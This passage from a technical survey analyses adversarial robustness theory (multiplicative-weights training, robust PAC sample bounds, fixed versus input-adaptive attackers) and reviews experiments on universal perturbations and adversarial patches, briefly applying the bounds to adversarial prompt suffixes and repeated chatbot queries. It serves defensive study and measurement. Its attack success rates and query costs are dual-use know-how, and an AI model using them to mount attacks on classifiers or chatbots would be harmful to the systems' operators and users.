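If OPT is above zero, training on all the copies minimises the average error over the transformations, which can be low even when the error under one of them is very high. With 100 transformations, a classifier that errs on 1% of inputs under 99 of them and on all inputs under the last has an average error of about 2%. Minimising the average would favour this classifier over one that errs on 5% of inputs under every transformation, although an attacker could make the first classifier err on every input by using the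 last transformation.

Montasser and colleagues deal with this by a repeated game (Algorithm 1). Each transformation carries a weight, and all weights start equal.

1. Draw training examples at random, and transform each one by a $T$ chosen at random in proportion to the weights.
2. Train the ordinary learner on the result to get a classifier $h_r$.
3. Measure the error of $h_r$ on the sample under each transformation, and multiply that transformation's weight by $e^{\eta\cdot\text{error}}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
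4. Rescale the weights to sum to 1, and repeat.

Transformations that cause the current classifier to err gain weight, so the next classifier has to handle them. This update scheme, called multiplicative weights, is known to guarantee that after $R$ rounds, the weighted error averaged over the rounds is at most $\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal{T}|/(2R)}$ below the average error under any single transformation. In every round, the ordinary learner also does nearly as well on the weighted mixture as the best classifier in the class, whose error on any mixture cannot exceed its worst-case error. Together, these bounds imply that the average error of $h_1,\dots,h_R$ under every transformation is at most $\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$ (Theorem 3.1).

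The theorem calls for $R=8\ln|\mathcal{T}|/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, each a complete training run. With 100 transformations and a tolerance of 0.1, that is $8\ln(100)/0.01$, or about 3,700 runs. The step size is then 0.1, so if the classifier errs half the time under one transformation and never under another, the first gains only about 5% in weight relative to the second in one round. For all suffixes of 20 tokens, the number of rounds rises only to about 173,000, but each round would have to update $10^{94}$ weights.

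The set also has to be finite. Montasser and colleagues give the example of a single point at 5 on the number line, labelled "negative", and transformations that shift it by 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Whichever shifts the training data include, an ordinary learner that fits a cut-off can place it just beyond the furthest shifted point, and then it fails on all larger shifts.

The algorithm outputs a list of classifiers from which to pick one at random for each input. The bound $\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$ averages over that pick, so it holds against an attacker who knows the list but commits to $T$ before the pick, but not against one who sees the pick first. Suppose there are three transformations and three classifiers, each wrong on 90% of inputs under a different transformation and never wrong under the other two. A fourth classifier is wrong on 31% of inputs under all three transformations,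 so OPT is 31%. However the transformations are weighted, at least one of the first three classifiers has a weighted error of at most 30%, so the algorithm always trains one of those three and never the fourth. A random pick then gives an error of about 30% under each transformation, but an attacker who sees which classifier was picked can choose the transformation under which it is wrong on 90% of inputs.

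A developer who picks one classifier at random and ships it takes this risk, since an attacker may be able to study the product. The developer can instead run all the classifiers on every input and take a majority vote, which leaves no random choice for an attacker to discover. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half the classifiers are wrong, so the vote's error rate is at most twice their average error rate, or $2(\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon)$. In the example, the vote is always right. In general, the doubled bound is useful only if OPT is small, and the vote requires running thousands of classifiers on every input.

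### When some transformations are hopeless

A defender unsure what to expect may put many transformations into the set, including some that no classifier can handle. A patch that hides the object is one such case. Worst-case training can then go badly wrong, as Montasser and colleagues show with three predictors and three transformations:

| | Error under $T_1$ | Error under $T_2$ | Error under $T_3$ |
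|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| $h_2$ | 1% | 49% | 49% |
| $h_3$ | 49% | 49% | 49% |

All three have a worst-case error of 49%, so the worst-case rule may return $h_3$. Montasser and colleagues instead propose returning the classifier whose error on the sample is at most $\varepsilon$ under as many transformations as possible, which here is $h_1$. With enough examples, if any classifier in the class has an error of at most $\varepsilon/3$ under $k$ transformations, the returned classifier has a true error of at most $3\varepsilon$ under at least $k$ transformations (Theorem 4.1). A defender can also weight the transformations by importance before counting them.

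This guarantee is weak against a deliberate attacker, who will use $T_3$ if it is available, and under $T_3$ $h_1$ is no better than $h_3$. The counting rule suits natural variation, or a list with implausible transformations that the defender does not want to dominate training. Another of their rules subtracts from each error the lowest error that any classifier in the class achieves under the same transformation. It also selects $h_1$ in this example, since the 49% error under $T_3$ is unavoidable and is subtracted for every classifier.

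### Learning against attackers who see the input

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn against an input-adaptive attacker, however many examples it has. The learner fails even though one classifier in the class has zero pointwise robust risk. The classifiers agree on all clean inputs that occur in the hard cases, but each misclassifies some altered versions of some inputs. The learner can avoid classifiers that make these errors near its training examples, but it cannot tell which ones make them near inputs it has not seen.

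They also proved that an improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every list of allowed changes. Their bound on the number of examples grew exponentially with the VC dimension, and for seven years nobody knew whether exponential growth was necessary.

In August 2026 Montasser, in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that it is not. If some classifier in the class is perfect against the attacker, on the order of

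$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples are enough. A month later Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, gave an independent proof by a different method. They also showed that $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples suffice when no classifier is perfect, where Montasser's bound has additional logarithmic factors. Both formulas match ordinary learning up to constants. No general bound can be lower, because an attacker who is allowed no changes at all is a special case.

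The match holds when each kind of learning is measured on its own hardest data distribution. On particular distributions, robust learning can still need more examples than ordinary learning. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro cite a result on data from two Gaussian clusters in $n$ dimensions, where ordinary learning needs the same number of examples whatever the dimension, but robust learning needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{n}/\log n$.

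### Why voting helps

Both 2026 learners use bagging, which trains the same procedure on many random subsamples and has the resulting classifiers vote. Here the procedure is a robust learner, which chooses the classifier with the fewest training examples on which an allowed change could cause an error. In Montasser's version, each run takes an initial stretch of the training data, of random length, and samples from it with replacement, drawing as many examples as the stretch contains.

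A single robust learner may misclassify some allowed altered version of almost every unseen input. But learners trained on different subsamples fail on different versions, so an attacker can beat their majority vote only with an altered input that misleads at least half of them. To prove that such inputs are rare, Montasser considers any fixed rule $\varphi$ that assigns to each input $x$ one of its allowed altered versions. Learning to classify $\varphi(x)$ is an ordinary learning problem, and a robust learner with no training errors solves it because it correctly classifies every allowed altered version of its training examples. The ordinary error bound therefore applies to every such rule, including the one that picks, for each input, the version that the largest share of robust learners would misclassify.

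The rule $\varphi$ is itself a transformation that depends on the data distribution and the training procedure, but not on the particular sample. Against a large enough vote, an input-adaptive attacker therefore gains little over one who committed to $\varphi$ beforehand. The argument does not extend to proper learners, because an attacker facing a single classifier can exploit quirks of the sample it was trained on.

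Hanneke and Shaeiri prove the result by counting. Their learner trains a classifier on every subset of the $m$ examples and takes the vote of all $2^m$ classifiers. Suppose an attacker can alter one example so that the vote of the classifiers trained without it is wrong. Then at least half of those classifiers misclassify the altered version, while every classifier trained with the example classifies it correctly. A classifier that gets the altered version wrong must therefore have been trained without the example.

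Suppose $q$ of the examples are vulnerable in this way. Then at least one sixteenth of all subsets give classifiers that make mistakes on at least $q/5$ of the $q$ altered versions. A class of VC dimension $d$ can produce only about $(eq/d)^d$ different patterns of mistakes on $q$ points, so many of these subsets must share a pattern. But subsets that share a pattern all lack the same $q/5$ or more examples, and at most a fraction $2^{-q/5}$ of all subsets do. This is impossible for large $q$, and Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that $q$ is at most $60d$. The vote's pointwise robust risk is therefore at most about $60d/m$ on average. With VC dimension 10 and 60,000 examples, this bound is about 1%.

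### What follows for a set of transformations

Combining these theorems with the 2024 model gives a further result, which is an inference from the papers and not a theorem in any of them. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be countable, meaning that one could number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that some classifier $h^*$ in $\mathcal{H}$ has zero error under every $T$ in the set. An input-adaptive attacker with the same transformations succeeds on an input if at least one of them makes $h^*$ err there. The probability of this is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

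$$\Pr\bigl(\text{some } T\in\mathcal{T}\text{ has } h^*(T(x))\neq y\bigr)\ \le\ \sum_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\Pr\bigl(h^*(T(x))\neq y\bigr)=0$$

So $h^*$ is also perfect against the input-adaptive attacker, and the 2026 theorems apply with $U(x)=\{T(x):T\in\mathcal{T}\}$. Leaving aside technical conditions, an improper learner needs on the order of $(\mathrm{vc}(\mathcal{H})+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples to bring the pointwise robust risk below $\varepsilon$. The fixed-transformation risk is never larger than the pointwise robust risk, so it also falls below $\varepsilon$.

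Montasser and colleagues left open whether improper learners could need fewer examples than the composed VC dimension requires. In this case they can, because the bound no longer depends on the composed dimension. The construction with 300 points satisfies the conditions, and the number of examples needed for it no longer grows with $k$. The defender is also protected against attackers who see the input, provided they use only transformations in $\mathcal{T}$.

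If the set of transformations is uncountable, an attacker who sees the input may always succeed even though each transformation succeeds with probability zero. Suppose inputs are random real numbers between 0 and 1, and for each number $t$, $T_t$ changes only the input $t$, to something the classifier gets wrong. Each $T_t$ succeeds with probability zero, but an attacker who sees $t$ can apply $T_t$. This problem doesn't arise for digital images or token strings of a given size, because there are only finitely many of them.

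The step also fails if $h^*$ has a small error instead of none. With an error of 1% under each of 100 transformations, the sum is 100%, and if the errors fall on different inputs, the pointwise robust risk is also 100%. Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem for imperfect classifiers still holds, but it compares the learner with the lowest *pointwise* risk in the class, which may be far above OPT. This argument does not settle whether an improper learner can avoid depending on the composed dimension when OPT is above zero.

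### What the defender still has to supply

These bounds limit the number of examples needed but not the computing time. Montasser proves that for some classes of VC dimension $d$, a learner that makes fewer than $2^{d+1}-1$ calls to the robust training procedure can fail regardless of the number of examples. For $d=20$ that is about two million training runs, although the number is much closer to $d$ for many natural classes, and the runs can proceed in parallel. Each run must also find the exact minimum of the robust training error. Adversarial training, the method used in practice, only searches approximately for damaging changes and may miss the worst ones.

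For large networks, even the number of examples required is impractically large. Montasser and colleagues cite a bound on the VC dimension of neural networks that grows with the number of parameters times the depth, which is 1.25 billion for a network with 50 layers and 25 million parameters. Their experiment uses only small networks that learn logical functions of 18 or 21 bits, and it doesn't include images or prompts.

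Checking a finished classifier against a short list of transformations is much easier than learning one, because the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the VC dimension. By a standard inequality, $\ln(2|\mathcal{T}|/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ fresh test examples are enough to estimate the error under every transformation to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$. For 100 transformations, estimating the error to within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 10,400 examples. For all $10^{94}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, it takes about 275,000 prompts. Collecting that many is feasible, but nobody could test them with every suffix.

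More data and computation cannot lower OPT. A richer class may contain a better classifier, but it usually has a higher VC dimension and needs more examples.

The theorems also don't limit the damage from a transformation the defender left out, even one that differs only slightly from those in the set. In the example on the number line, a learner prepared for shifts of up to 10 may place its cut-off just above 15, the furthest point it has to get right. Its fixed-transformation risk is then zero, but an attacker who shifts the point by 11 succeeds every time.

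## How much an attacker gains by seeing the input first

Suppose the defender's set $\mathcal{T}$ includes every alteration an attacker could make. A fixed attacker and an input-adaptive attacker both choose from this set, and differ only in whether they choose before or after seeing the input. The gap between the fixed-transformation risk and the pointwise robust risk therefore measures how much an attacker gains by seeing the input first.

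### Why the fixed attacker never does better

As before, $U(x)$ contains the results $T(x)$ for all $T$ in $\mathcal{T}$. For any one of these transformations and any labelled input,

$$\mathbf{1}\{h(T(x))\neq y\}\ \le\ \sup_{z\in U(x)}\mathbf{1}\{h(z)\neq y\}$$

because $T(x)$ is one of the items in $U(x)$. Averaging over inputs turns the left side into the error rate under $T$ and the right side into $R_{\text{pt}}(h)$. The right side is the same for every $T$, so it also bounds the error under the worst one:

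$$R_{\text{fix}}(h)\le R_{\text{pt}}(h)$$

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) prove this inequality for universal perturbations in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*. They add that the ordinary error rate is no larger than either risk if the attacker may also leave the input unchanged.

The two risks are equal if a single transformation succeeds on every input where at least one transformation succeeds. They can also differ greatly, as with the day and night stickers.

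### Two classes on a line

Let each input be a single number. Half the inputs come from a negative class, normally distributed with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and half from a positive class with mean +2 and the same standard deviation. The classifier labels inputs of 0 or more positive and the rest negative. Let $Q(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. Without an attacker, the classifier errs when an input falls more than 2 from its class mean, toward the other class, which happens with probability $Q(2)$, or 2.3%.

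The attacker may now shift inputs by up to 1.5 in either direction. A fixed attacker who adds 1.5 to every input moves the centre of the negative class to −0.5, where the classifier gets $Q(0.5)$, or 30.9%, of that class wrong. The positive class moves to 3.5, further from the threshold, and its error falls to 0.02%. The average error across the two classes is 15.4%. Subtracting 1.5 gives the same average, and smaller shifts cause fewer errors.

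An attacker who sees each input and knows its correct label shifts negative inputs up and positive inputs down. The error is then 30.9% in both classes, twice the error that the constant shift causes.

No classifier can get below 30.9% error here. Pydi and Jog (2019) prove in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* that when the two classes are equally likely normal distributions of equal spread, as here, the midpoint between the means is the best possible threshold against an input-adaptive attacker whose limit is less than half the distance between the means. If the limit is 2 or more, no classifier does better than a coin toss.

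The threshold at 0 is also the best defence against constant shifts. Suppose the attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to add or subtract 1.5. Positive inputs then cluster around 0.5 and 3.5, and negative ones around −0.5 and −3.5. A shifted input is more likely to come from the positive class if it is above 0 and from the negative class if it is below, so the threshold at 0 has the lowest possible error against this attacker, 15.4%. Every other classifier averages at least 15.4% error over the two shifts, so its error is at least that high under one of them.

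An attacker between these two must use the same shift for a small group of inputs. Mummadi and colleagues define a risk for this case and show that it falls or stays the same each time the group size doubles. On the line, a shift shared by two random inputs gives an error of 28.5%, one shared by 64 inputs gives about 18%, and the figure approaches 15.4% as the group grows. Mummadi and colleagues train with such groups because finding a universal perturbation at every training step would take too much computation. Perturbations shared within small groups take about as much computation as separate ones and give a closer upper bound on the universal risk.

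### A single rule written in advance

A fixed attacker on the line could use a more complex map than a constant shift. The attacker could move any number within 1.5 of the threshold just across it and leave all other numbers unchanged. This rule is a single function $T$ that the attacker can write down before seeing any input.

Positive inputs between 0 and 1.5 now become errors, and they make up $Q(0.5)-Q(2)$, or 28.6%, of the class. The 0.02% below −1.5 remain errors. The inputs between −1.5 and 0, which the classifier used to get wrong, are now classified correctly. The negative class behaves the same way, so the overall error is 28.6%.

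| Attacker | Error |
|---|---|
| No attacker | 2.3% |
| One constant shift for all inputs | 15.4% |
| One rule for all inputs, fixed in advance | 28.6% |
| Best shift for each input, with the label known | 30.9% |

The rule falls short of the last row only because it doesn't use the label, so it sometimes corrects one of the classifier's mistakes. No other rule based on the number alone does better, because near the threshold this one already makes the classifier give the less likely label, and further out no allowed shift changes the classifier's answer.

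This attacker therefore loses about two percentage points by choosing early and another thirteen by being restricted to a constant shift. A patch or suffix is limited in the same way as the constant shift, because it makes the same replacement in every picture or prompt, regardless of which side of a decision boundary the input is on.

A more elaborate rule needs something to carry it out. Mummadi and colleagues point out that an attacker who tailors attacks to the input must know each input and compute a perturbation for it as it arrives. A printed sheet of paper can't do this, but a program that intercepts the camera's images could. Such a program would be a fixed attack by the formal definition, since its author chose the function beforehand, but it would behave like an input-adaptive attacker.

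A guarantee against fixed attacks can be easier to obtain than one against input-adaptive attackers because $\mathcal{T}$ is restricted to simple maps. If the defender included every function that respects the limit of 1.5 in $\mathcal{T}$, the best achievable fixed-transformation risk on the line would rise from 15.4% to at least 28.6%.

### When maps chosen in advance are just as strong

The attacker recovers the two missing percentage points if allowed to write a separate rule for each label. For positive inputs, the rule moves any number between 0 and 1.5 to below the threshold and leaves the rest unchanged. The rule for negative inputs is its mirror image. Together, the two rules produce exactly 30.9%.

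Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that this holds far more generally. Suppose there are two labels, 0 and 1, and the attacker may move each input by a distance of at most $\epsilon$. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be maps that respect this limit, the first for inputs with label 0 and the second for inputs with label 1. Then

$$\sup_{f_0,f_1}\ \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\bigl(h(f_y(x))\neq y\bigr)=R_{\text{pt}}(h)$$

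and some pair of maps attains the supremum (Theorem 3). An attacker who commits to the best pair does as well as one who decides afresh for each input. Choosing the altered input at random doesn't help the attacker either, because the risk for randomised attacks lies between the two sides of this equation.

If there were finitely many inputs, the result would follow immediately, because the attacker could list the worst altered version of each one in advance. But a continuous space has uncountably many inputs, and an arbitrary list of choices may be so irregular that its error rate is undefined. The theorem therefore allows only measurable maps, for which the error rate is defined. The main step in the proof is to find a measurable map that sends every point within reach of the region where the classifier errs into that region.

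The theorem also requires the set of inputs that the classifier labels 1 to be a Borel set, as practically any region a program could define is. For the wider category of Lebesgue-measurable sets, Pydi and Jog prove the equality for an attacker who replaces each class's distribution with a nearby one, but not for an attacker who uses maps. If the loss is a graded score instead of a count of errors, their proof for maps requires the loss to be upper semi-continuous, which roughly means that its value at a point can't be lower than the values it approaches nearby.

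These conditions don't matter for digital images and token strings of limited length, because there are finitely many inputs and the attacker can list the worst altered version for each input and label. This also works when the allowed changes aren't limited by distance, as with patches. The list would be too long to store, but the formulas don't account for storage.

The transformations in Montasser and colleagues' model see only the input, so one of them can't always do the work of a pair. The possible loss is easy to bound. Let $c(x)$ be the most likely label for $x$, and let the attacker apply the map for $c(x)$ whatever the true label is. This gives the same result as the pair except when $y\neq c(x)$, so the error is at least

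$$R_{\text{pt}}(h)-\Pr(y\neq c(x))$$

On the line, the subtracted term is 2.3%. If every input has only one possible correct label, the term is zero and a single map does as well as the input-adaptive attacker. So an attacker who must choose the map before seeing the input loses little or nothing, provided the map can be as complicated as necessary.

### A choice among N fixed attacks

Real attackers often have a short list of finished patches or suffixes. Let the list be $T_1,\dots,T_N$, and let $E_i$ be the event that the classifier errs on a random input after $T_i$. An attacker who sees the input succeeds if at least one of these events occurs. Adding up the separate probabilities, as in the countable case earlier, gives

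$$R_{\text{pt}}(h)=\Pr(E_1\cup\dots\cup E_N)\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^N\Pr(E_i)\ \le\ N\,R_{\text{fix}}(h)$$

Seeing the input first therefore multiplies the error by at most $N$. The factor is exactly $N$ when all the attacks have the same error rate and no input fails under more than one of them. The day and night stickers are an example, with $N=2$.

The example on the line comes very close to the bound. The attacker has infinitely many shifts, but only two matter, because any input that fails under an allowed shift also fails under the largest shift up or the largest shift down. The bound is 30.9% (twice 15.4%, before rounding), and the exact risk is lower only by the 0.02% of inputs that fail under both shifts.

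Suppose each attack on a list has an error rate of 3%. The gain from choosing then depends on how much the failures overlap:

| Number of attacks | Same inputs fail each time | Failures independent | As little overlap as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 14.1% | 15% |
| 20 | 3% | 45.6% | 60% |
| 100 | 3% | 95.2% | 100% |

The independent column is $1-(1-0.03)^N$. Patches on an actual list probably succeed on the same images more often than this assumes, since an image that the classifier gets wrong without any patch will usually stay wrong with one. But if their successes are even moderately independent, a long list is dangerous even when no single patch on it looks serious.

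A tester can measure this by running all $N$ attacks on the same inputs. The share of inputs that fail under the worst single attack estimates the fixed-transformation risk, and the share that fail under at least one attack estimates the pointwise robust risk for the list. The second estimate needs fewer inputs because it is a single average. For 100 attacks, the inequality used earlier gives about 4,600 inputs instead of 10,400 for an estimate within two percentage points with 95% confidence. The second share can't be determined from a paper that reports only each attack's separate success rate.

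The bound can also turn a fixed guarantee into a pointwise one, but the fixed guarantee must be stricter as $N$ grows. To guarantee a pointwise robust risk below 5% against 100 attacks with this bound, the defender needs a fixed-transformation risk below 0.05%. For the $10^{94}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, that risk would have to be below $5\times10^{-96}$, which no test could establish.

### Who chooses when

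An attacker may wait for other kinds of information besides the input. The table shows which choices each risk covers, assuming the alteration is in the set the defender considered.

| When the attacker chooses | Fixed-transformation risk | Pointwise robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model is trained | Covers it | Covers it |
| After training, with full knowledge of the model | Covers it | Covers it |
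| After seeing the input | Does not cover it | Covers it |
| After seeing the defender's random draw | Only if computed separately for each draw, without seeing the input | Only if computed separately for each draw |
| After feedback from the live system | Only feedback on earlier, unrelated inputs | Covers one final attempt on a model that does not change or answer at random |

An attacker who prints a patch published years ago chose it before the model was trained. If the defender knows which patch it is, the defence can do much better than either risk suggests. On the line, a defender who knows that the attacker will add 1.5 can move the threshold up to 1.5 and bring the error back to 2.3%. But if the attacker subtracts 1.5 instead, the error is 42.1%, compared with 15.4% for the original threshold. A developer who tunes a defence to a static test set faces the same danger.

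The fixed-transformation risk uses the worst $T$ for a trained classifier, so it already allows for an attacker who knows the parameters, the defence and the distribution of inputs, and lacks only the particular input.

The pointwise robust risk assumes that the attacker acts after seeing the input and knows the correct label, which an actual attacker may have to guess.

Some defences make random choices while they run. Randomised smoothing, for example, adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) let the attacker know everything about a defence except its private randomness. They note that if randomised smoothing uses only a few noisy copies, an attacker who acts after the noise is drawn can easily defeat it, whatever the noise.

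An attacker who chooses after a randomised defence has made its random draw can gain a great deal without seeing the input, as the earlier example with three classifiers showed. The definition of risk for such a defence therefore has to specify whether the attacker chooses before or after the draw. The guarantee that Montasser and colleagues give for their random predictor covers only attackers who choose before it.

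An attacker might put up a new patch every day, using the previous days' results to choose it. If the inputs are independent, the expected error on each day is still at most the fixed-transformation risk, because the attacker commits to each patch before that day's input arrives. This bound may not hold if the inputs are dependent, because the attacker can then learn about the next input from earlier results. For example, if a sticker designed for night worked a minute ago, it is probably still night.

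Feedback on the current input is more useful, because the attacker can try one alteration after another until something works. The pointwise robust risk already covers this search if the model's answers aren't random and only the final attempt counts, because it counts an input as a failure whenever any allowed alteration succeeds. Chatbots, however, usually choose their words partly at random, and a user can send the same prompt again. Both formulas count only one attempt, but if each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 64%.

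The defender can also move last, by updating the model on the incoming batch of altered, unlabelled inputs before classifying it. The classifier then depends on the attack, so neither formula applies as written. Chen and colleagues broke an earlier defence of this kind with attacks that took the update into account. Against their strongest attacks, their own version was 53.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, compared with 41.1% for ordinary adversarial training. They also prove that in one theoretical setting a defender who updates the model can achieve some robustness where a defender with a fixed model can achieve none. They caution that their method needs a lot of computation.

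### Adversaries who corrupt a data sample

Learning theory makes a similar comparison between an adaptive adversary, who sees a data sample before corrupting it, and an oblivious one, who does not. For example, the adaptive adversary may replace up to 5% of the examples in the sample, while the oblivious one may choose a new distribution that differs from the original by at most 5%. As with the two risks, the formulas differ in whether the adversary's choice comes before or after the average over random data.

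The remedy mentioned earlier, running the algorithm on a random subset of a larger sample, removes the adaptive adversary's advantage at only a polynomial cost in examples, as Blanc and Valiant proved in 2024. For an algorithm that uses $n$ examples, the results against the two adversaries match to within $\varepsilon$ if the size of the larger sample is of the order of

$$\frac{n^4(\ln d)^2}{\varepsilon^4}$$

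where $d$ is the largest number of values that one example can have after corruption, including its original value. Here the defender's random draw comes after the adversary's choice, and the adversary can't tailor the corruption to examples that the algorithm may never use. The price can be very high. With $n=100$, $d=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about 480 billion examples, before an unspecified constant factor.

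Some increase in the number of examples is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant consider a learner who must estimate the size of a subset of the numbers from 1 to $M$ from uniform random draws. About $\sqrt{M}$ examples are enough against an oblivious adversary who removes data, ignoring logarithmic factors, but the learner needs about $M$ against an adaptive one. If $M$ is a million, that is roughly a thousand examples versus a million. An estimate from a small sample has to rely on how often values repeat, and an adversary who sees the sample can delete the repeats.

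When the number of possible values is unlimited, the gap can become infinite. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, study learners who must estimate an unknown distribution from a known class while an adversary may add examples but not remove any. They construct a class that is learnable when the adversary is oblivious but not when it is adaptive, however large the sample. This doesn't contradict the 2024 theorem, whose required sample size grows with the logarithm of $d$, because here $d$ has no limit. Lechner and colleagues call their example somewhat contrived.

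Neither result establishes how much a test-time attacker gains by seeing the input. In the statistical problem, the algorithm produces one answer from many examples, so the clean ones can outweigh the corrupted ones. At test time, the attacker may alter every input, and each wrong answer counts as an error.

More data can't eliminate the gap at test time either. On the line, the lowest possible errors against the two attackers are 15.4% and 30.9%, even for a defender who knows both distributions exactly. No counterpart of the 2024 equivalence theorem therefore holds for these two risks.

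As shown earlier, an attacker limited to a countable set of transformations gains nothing by seeing the input if the classifier is already correct under all of them. The 2025 separation doesn't change this, because it concerns what a learner can infer from a corrupted sample.

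## Laboratory experiments on image patches

In the example on the line, an attacker who saw each input caused twice as many errors as one limited to a constant shift. Nobody can calculate the two risks exactly for photographs, because no formula describes which photographs a classifier will receive. Researchers estimate them by attacking trained networks, usually on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. An attack that succeeds on 80% of images shows that the risk is at least 80%, but an attack may fail only because the search was poor.

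### The first universal attacks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their universal perturbation from attacks on individual images. Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and works through a set of training photographs. Whenever the pattern fails to change a photograph's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would do so and adds it to the pattern. It then trims the pattern so that no pixel value changes by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. It goes through the set repeatedly until the pattern changes the labels of enough photographs.

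The researchers built each pattern from 10,000 photographs and tested it on 50,000 others. Across six networks, the patterns changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of the test photographs. The rates for the photographs used to build the patterns were within two percentage points of these, so an attacker loses little by not having seen the target image. On GoogLeNet, one of the six networks, a pattern built from only 500 photographs still changed more than 30% of the labels.

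Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, once the pattern was added, GoogLeNet gave images from most classes one of a few dominant labels. They suggest that these labels occupy large regions of image space, which may explain why one pattern works on such different pictures. A constant shift on the line could hurt only one of the two classes at a time, but with 1,000 classes, a single direction can apparently lead out of most of them at once.

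The first universal patches appeared in work by Brown and colleagues in 2017 and in *LaVAN* in 2018. *LaVAN* optimised each patch for one known network. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) later tested the *LaVAN* method on three ImageNet networks. Patches covering 2% of the image produced the attacker's chosen label in 79%, 51% and 85% of cases.

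### Universal and image-specific patches

These results show that fixed attacks can be strong, but not how much stronger an input-adaptive attack would be. The closest comparison for patches is in *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022), which attacked two standard networks, a VGG and a ResNet. In one experiment, the attacker knew the network and optimised both the content and the position of a patch separately for each image. The paper's longer 2020 preprint adds universal patches for the same networks, tested at random positions on images not used to make them. In both experiments, an attack succeeded only if the network gave the label the attacker had chosen.

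| White-box patch | Size in pixels | Share of image | Success on VGG | Success on ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made and placed for each image | 40 × 40 | 3.2% | 99.4% | 94.8% |
| Universal, at random positions | 50 × 50 | 5.0% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

The success rates are nearly identical, but the universal patch has 56% more area, which in this test made up for its not being optimised for the particular image. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different optimisation procedures and the success rates on VGG are too close to 100% to show much difference. A smaller image-specific patch might have done almost as well. When any wrong label counted as a success, image-specific patches of 20 by 20 pixels, less than 1% of the image, made the VGG misclassify 98.3% of images and the ResNet 82.2%.

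Croce and colleagues also tested attackers who see only the network's scores. Their method repaints a small random square of the patch and keeps the change if the score of the desired label improves. On the VGG, its success rate was 72.7% with image-specific patches of 40 by 40 pixels and 70.8% with universal patches of 50 by 50.

The two attacks differ much more in the number of queries they need than in their success rates. An image-specific patch took about 22,900 queries on average, and the attacker must repeat the search for every new image. The search for a universal patch took 3 million queries, because it ran for 100,000 steps and tested each candidate on 30 training images. An attacker who targets more than about 130 images therefore needs fewer queries with a universal patch.

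*Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) reports that a single texture for all images outperformed a competing attack that worked on each image separately. This result is consistent with the inequality between the two risks. If both attackers may make the same changes, it means that the competing attack searched badly. Published success rates for image-by-image attacks can therefore understate the advantage of seeing the input, especially when the attacker has few queries.

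### Choosing the position for each image

An attacker with a finished patch can still adapt to the image by choosing where to put it. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, tested this by placing premade patches at every second pixel position across ImageNet photographs, and they call the resulting collection PatchMap. They took the patches from *ImageNet-Patch* and tested them on a ResNet-50 that had not been used to make them. They used only photographs that the network classified correctly without a patch, and counted any change of label as a success.

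The table gives their results for two 50-by-50-pixel patches, each named after the label it was meant to produce.

| Position of the patch | "Plate" patch | "Electric guitar" patch |
|---|---|---|
| Preset, near the centre | 32% | 27% |
| Random | 39% | 32% |
| Over the main object, found by separate software | 46% | 36% |
| The worst of all tested positions for each image | 84% | 94% |

In the model, each position is a separate transformation, and the last row estimates the pointwise robust risk for the whole set of positions on these photographs. The table omits the success rate of the best single position for all images, which would give the fixed-transformation risk. That position must succeed at least as often as a random one, so choosing the position separately for each image multiplies the success rate by at most about 2.2 for the first patch and 2.9 for the second.

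The third row describes an attacker who can see the picture but cannot query the network. This attacker uses image-segmentation software, which marks the pixels that belong to an object, to cover as much of the object as possible. This adds only seven and four percentage points over random placement. To get the rest of the gain shown in the last row, the attacker must know how the network responds to the patch at each position in that particular image, which requires testing patches on the network or a close copy of it.

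The figures in the last row also include successes that have little to do with the patch's design. With thousands of positions to choose from, an attacker could probably find one where even a plain grey square changes the label of a borderline photograph, or where the patch hides the part that identifies the object. This is a particular concern with the two smallest patches, of 10 by 10 pixels, which fooled the network from at least one position on 69% and 71% of photographs. A patch of this size covers 0.2% of the image (100 of 50,176 pixels), not about 2% as Kimhi and colleagues state.

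### Stored patches on unfamiliar networks

Most of the attackers described so far knew the network or could query it. Success fell sharply when they could do neither. In *Sparse-RS*, universal patches that produced the chosen label in 99.6% of cases on the VGG never did so on the ResNet. Patches made for the ResNet dropped from 94.9% success there to 3.3% on the VGG. Universal frames, which change only the pixels along the edge of the picture, dropped from over 99% on the network they were made for to zero on the other. According to the preprint, Brown and colleagues had reported a similarly low success rate for patches of this size on a network they had not used to make them.

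Pintor and colleagues optimised each patch on three networks at once to try to make it work on other networks too. They used 20 training photographs per patch and varied the patch's angle and position. They then tested the ten patches on 5,000 photographs, using the original three networks and others.

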